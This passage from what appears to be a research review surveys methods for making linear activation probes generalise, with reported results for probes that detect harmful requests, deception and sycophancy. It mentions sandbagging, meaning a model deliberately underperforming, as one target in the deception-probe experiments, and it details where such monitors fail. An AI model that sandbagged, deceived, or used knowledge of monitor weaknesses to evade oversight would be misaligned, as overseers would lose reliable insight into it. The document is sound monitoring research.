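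| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Training on sixteen datasets was therefore not enough to close the gap. One likely reason is that 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can classify those prompts by recognising the dataset. A linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on a dataset where half the prompts were malicious.

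The AUROC for left-out datasets pools the scores of 17 probes. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if both rank their own test prompts well, so some of the gap may be a threshold problem. The study also measures how much of the problem remains after training on many datasets without comparing this to training on a few, so we can't tell how much the variety helped.

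Seven standard fixes for this kind of failure changed the average result by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. They included giving some examples more weight, balancing the classes, and training the classifier so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset. The worst fix was removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, which lowered the average by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Changes on individual left-out datasets were much larger, including a gain of 21.4 points on one and a loss of 34.4 on another. Some of the directions that identify datasets evidently also carry information about harm, so removing them all is too crude.

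The content of the training texts may matter more than the number of datasets. In a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a linear probe for harmful intent on malicious requests from HarmBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Probes trained on the same two sources in *False Sense of Security* had relied heavily on sentence form. The DeepMind researchers noticed that only the Alpaca prompts included questions, so they first removed differences in format. They then disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request, so alarming words appeared in both classes.

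The probe's AUROC was about 0.999 on other datasets with jailbreaks and harmless tasks it hadn't seen. The post doesn't test which of the changes was responsible, and the new tasks, such as repeating a request in capitals, were similar in kind to those in training. Still, the result suggests that the earlier failures were largely due to the training data and that a plain linear probe can do much better. The training data for a wrongness probe could similarly include acceptable texts that mention a wrong act, such as "She corrected the spelling in a report about a stolen bike".

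### Limiting the directions a probe can use

A researcher can also choose a few directions u₁, …, uₖ, reduce each activation to the k numbers x·u₁, …, x·uₖ, and train the probe on those. The result is still a linear probe, but its weight vector has to be a combination of the chosen directions:

w = a₁u₁ + … + aₖuₖ

In the invented example where formal style always accompanied fairness, leaving out the number for style would have raised the AUROC from 0.03 to 0.92 on texts with the pairing reversed, but it would also have lowered the source score. The main difficulty with this method is knowing which directions to leave out.

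Yoo and Skapars tried this with deception probes in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The source data came from role-play scenarios. Two of the targets concerned an agent's insider trading ("report" and "confirm"), and the third concerned sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which the source activations varied most. To see whether a good subset existed, they built one step by step:

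1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each component in turn, train a probe on the source data each time, and keep the component that most improves the AUROC on labelled target texts.
3. Stop when no component adds more than 0.001.

They selected components on four-fifths of the target texts and tested the probe on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth they held out. On average, they selected 15 components for the insider-trading report, 14 for sandbagging and 8 for the third target.

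The second method used no target labels. For each of the 100 components, a language model read the eight source texts that scored highest on it and the eight that scored lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would generalise. No component got more than 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that got a 6 in both runs.

| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
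| Trained on the source, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the source, components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on the source, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Taking the choice made with target labels as the ceiling, the descriptions closed

(0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) = 0.175 / 0.223 = 78%

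of the gap for the insider-trading report and

(0.662 − 0.606) / (0.832 − 0.606) = 0.056 / 0.226 = 25%

for sandbagging. With the target-trained probe as the ceiling, the shares are 76% and 21%. The third target is the one with too little room for improvement, since the original probe already scored 0.874 on it.

Simpler ways of choosing components did worse. The 19 components with the most variance transferred much worse than the 19 chosen by description. Those with the largest weights in the source probe transferred about as well as the full activation, which makes sense if the source probe relies most on features of the role-play data. More surprisingly, those with the largest weights in a *target-trained* probe gave an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging. A component can separate honest from deceptive texts in both datasets but with opposite signs, and a probe that learns its weights from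 the source then gives that component the wrong sign for the target.

The evidence covers one model and one source dataset, and the method failed to recover most of the gap on the harder of the two informative targets. Yoo and Skapars also took layer 15 from earlier research that found it best for transfer between domains. If that research used similar deception data, the choice of layer already reflected some information about the targets.

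The directions can also come from separate data. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer ten questions about disclosure while playing eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations over each character's answers and applied principal component analysis to the averages. The first component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. They trained probes on only the first three components, using one deception dataset at a time, and tested them on four others. For sycophancy, they derived components from a second set of characters, including a flatterer and a blunt adviser.

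Transfer improved for most pairs of datasets, mainly those where the ordinary probe had transferred badly. Some in-distribution scores fell, as in the fairness example. A set of components built from both groups of characters also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. None of this used target labels. However, the sycophancy test sets have only 22 to 40 examples. At an AUROC of 0.7, even 40 balanced examples give a standard error of about 0.08, so many of the individual improvements could be noise.

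All the activations in this experiment came from the model's own responses. Some researchers expect this to help probes transfer, because a deployed monitor would also run on the model's own text, but Mahadik and Skapars don't compare it with training on text the model didn't write.

For a value probe, the characters could be a fair and an unfair manager. Their manners and moods would need to vary independently of their fairness, or the components would capture the stereotype of an unfair boss.

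### Adding a question to the prompt

Another approach changes the activations by asking the model a question about the text before recording them. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after each passage and trained the probe on the activation at the last token. They think the question leads the model to gather the relevant information at that token.

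The researchers tested whether probes for violence and harassment transferred from English to other languages and from single messages to conversations, using a version of GPT-4o that has since been superseded. In all four cases, the added question improved transfer or left it unchanged, compared with ordinary probes that did equally well on the kind of data they were trained on. The method needs no labels for the new kind of data, but the model has to process extra text. A developer willing to do that could instead compare the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No", which Tillman and Mossing found to be a strong baseline when training data were scarce.

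David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, studied which part of the question improves transfer. They added different sentences to prompts from 13 datasets and tested probes for malicious prompts by leaving out one dataset at a time. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with adding nothing.

| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
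| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B" | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| An instruction to classify it as "malicious" or "benign" | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones, and in Llama and Gemma their results were statistically equivalent to within 0.02. But naming the real classes helped when the threshold allowed only 1% false alarms. In Gemma, the added instruction also made the directions from different datasets more alike, and transfer between sources rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Llama and Qwen already scored 0.93 and 0.96 on that test without the instruction.

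The gains were largest where the ordinary probe was weakest. In Llama, the AUROC on HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91. But an added sentence can also lower the score, as the instruction to read carefully did on one dataset, from 0.83 to 0.63. The instruction to classify by length, another irrelevant criterion, raised Gemma's score by 0.03 and lowered Llama's by 0.016. Researchers should therefore test several wordings on source datasets left out of training, and compare them with both a neutral sentence and no added sentence.

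David and Fomin don't claim that the better probe detects harmfulness itself, and the success of "A" and "B" is a good reason for caution. The same question follows every text, so it can't act as a cue for the label. But it may make any difference between the two classes easier for the probe to detect, including a surface cue that appears in many datasets. A value probe with an added question would therefore need the same tests with rewritten texts as one without.

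### Sparse autoencoder features

Another option is to train the probe on the features (learned directions) of a sparse autoencoder instead of on the activation. If each feature stood for one concept, a probe that used only a few might avoid irrelevant cues. The experiments so far mostly go against this idea.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared feature-based probes with logistic regression on the activations across 113 classification tasks, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. For eight tasks, the probes were also tested on texts that differed from the training texts, for instance in language or in how names were written. Logistic regression generally transferred better. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text, because it wasn't active on the French phrase.

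Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, much as Yoo and Skapars later did with components. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved transfer by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change in text, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

Results on harmful requests are similar, with one exception. In the DeepMind experiment, probes with about 20 features fitted the source data but transferred worse than the ordinary probe. Tillman and Mossing found that features hurt transfer in two of their four cases. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, probes tested on a dataset left out of training had an AUROC of 0.838 with features and 0.912 with activations in Llama 3.1 8B. The exception is Gemma 3 27B, where probes were more accurate with features (76.2%) than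 with activations (68.3%). Accuracy depends on the threshold, so this doesn't show that the features ranked the prompts better.

Features are more useful for finding out what is wrong with a dataset. The DeepMind team noticed the questions in Alpaca because of a feature for question marks. *When Benchmarks Lie* offers a more systematic check. For each feature j, it compares the weight wⱼ from all the datasets with the weight wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ from training without dataset i, and takes the lowest ratio:

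rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

A value near 1 means the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is left out. A value near zero or below means its role depends on a single dataset. With a cut-off of 0.5, 14 of the 50 highest-weighted features in Llama failed the check. Removing them barely changed the AUROC, because other features took their place. The check is therefore better for finding texts to rewrite than for repairing a finished probe. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a researcher can also find such cues without an autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe on a large collection of text and reading the highest-scoring text.

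### Centroids instead of activations

An activation can contain information that the model never uses. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, propose training probes on a different vector, which describes how a part of the model responds to its input. They call it a centroid:

μ = Jᵀ1

J is the matrix of derivatives of the component's outputs with respect to its inputs, and 1 is a vector of ones. The centroid is therefore the gradient of the sum of the outputs. Suppose a component has two inputs and its outputs are max(0, x₁ − x₂) and 2x₁. When x₁ is larger than x₂, the outputs add up to 3x₁ − x₂, so the centroid is (3, −1). When x₁ is smaller, the first output is zero and the centroid is (2, 0). The inputs (5, 1) and (3, 2) have the same centroid because the component applies the same linear function to both.

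Walker and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures of clothes with added colours. When colour was unrelated to the type of clothing, a probe could still detect the colour from the activations, but much less well from the centroids. They also built difference-of-means probes at layer 12 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on true and false statements. Centroid probes generalised better than activation probes. The method needs no target labels, and computing the centroids took only 10% to 15% longer.

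However, that test used training texts to which the model assigned high or low probability, with no connection to facts. Better transfer from likelihood to truth isn't clearly an advantage, since a truth probe should give a plausible falsehood a low score. A more relevant test would train on one set of true and false statements and test on another. Centroids also may not remove the cues that interfere with value probes, such as violence, sentiment and formality. They filter out features the model doesn't use, but these cues are useful for predicting text.

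### Long texts and conversations

When the new texts are much longer than the training texts, how a probe combines its token scores can matter more than its direction. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The test data also included harmful requests embedded in large collections of code, and its harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

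An attention probe, one of the methods they compared, learns which tokens to give more weight to and takes a weighted average. With one attention head, the score is

Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it, q determines the weights, and v gives the token scores. In a very long text, thousands of irrelevant tokens with small weights can still drown out a short harmful request. Kramár and colleagues therefore computed the weighted average within every window of ten tokens and kept the highest result.

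| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention over the whole text | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention within windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
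| Attention over the whole text, also trained on long texts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |

Using windows solved most of the problem with long texts, without any long training examples. Training on long texts worked slightly better but took 22 times the resources. Taking a maximum isn't enough by itself. A linear probe that scored each prompt by its highest moving average found nearly all the attacks but also flagged one in seven harmless prompts.

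The multi-turn results are less clear. Windows reduced the rate of missed attacks from 35.9% to 26.3% but raised the false-alarm rate from 3.3% to 11.5%. A lower threshold might have had the same effect. The false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/61, so there were probably only 61 harmless conversations, in which case the increase was five conversations. The training data also included similar conversations, so these weren't a new type of text.

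Taking the maximum score over windows works for a value probe only when a short passage can reveal the concept. For example, whether a manager treated two employees fairly may depend on messages thousands of tokens apart, and no ten-token window contains both.

### Reusing a probe on a new version of a model

Some tests keep the same texts but change the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trains probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It then applies each model's probes, with the original scaling, to two successors of that model. These are the developer's chat version and a distilled version, which was trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

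The difference between the average unsafe prompt and the average safe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.010 for the distilled models and by at most +0.027 for the chat models. On the second test set, which the probes had not been trained on, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 across both kinds of successor.

The distilled models' directions had rotated by angles with cosines of 0.82 to 0.86, so a probe might have kept only 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes. It actually kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was towards directions along which the prompts hardly vary. Such directions also made ordinary cosines a poor guide to transfer between truth datasets.

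Reusing a probe needs no labels from the new model, but it can't improve the probe, and these probes already tended to flag harmless prompts that sounded harmful. It also won't work after every kind of training. The preference probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on Qwen 3.5 122B failed on a version of the model fine-tuned to be a sadist. Distillation on reasoning may leave the model's representation of harm mostly unchanged, but training on a new character changes the preferences that a preference probe is meant to detect.

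### What has been tried on values, and where to start

Training on varied data has the most direct support from tests on moral text. Reblitz-Richardson tested probes on new constructions, and Shi tested them on sources left out of training. The probes transferred in most of these tests, but none measured how much the variety helped.

The experiments with subspaces, added questions, centroids and windows concerned deception, sycophancy, factual truth or harmful requests. Of the topics tested, harassment, in Tillman and Mossing's study, is probably the closest to a social norm. The results may not carry over to fairness or loyalty, where the labels are less certain. Choosing components by description is a particular problem for values, because what counts as fairness would depend partly on how the language model rates the descriptions.

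For a value probe that ranks new texts badly, a sensible order is:

1. Improve the source texts. Add sources that differ in format and authorship, include both labels in each, and write examples that break the strongest surface cues. Choose the layer and the penalty by leaving out whole datasets. This is the most laborious step, but every later one depends on it.
2. If the target texts are much longer, score windows or single messages instead of averaging everything. This may require no new labels at all.
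3. Add a classification question, using the same wording in training and in use. Keep it only if it does better than a neutral sentence and the probe does better than the model's own answer to the question.
4. Restrict the probe to components chosen by description or built from contrasting characters. Check on a left-out source dataset that they do better than the same number of components chosen by variance.
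5. Try centroids if the cheaper methods fail. Sparse autoencoder features are more useful in the first step, for finding cues, than as a replacement for activations.
6. Label some target texts and add them to the training data. If the model represents the concept in those texts, this is the most dependable remedy. Those texts then belong to the source, and measuring transfer requires another dataset that played no part in training or in any of these choices.
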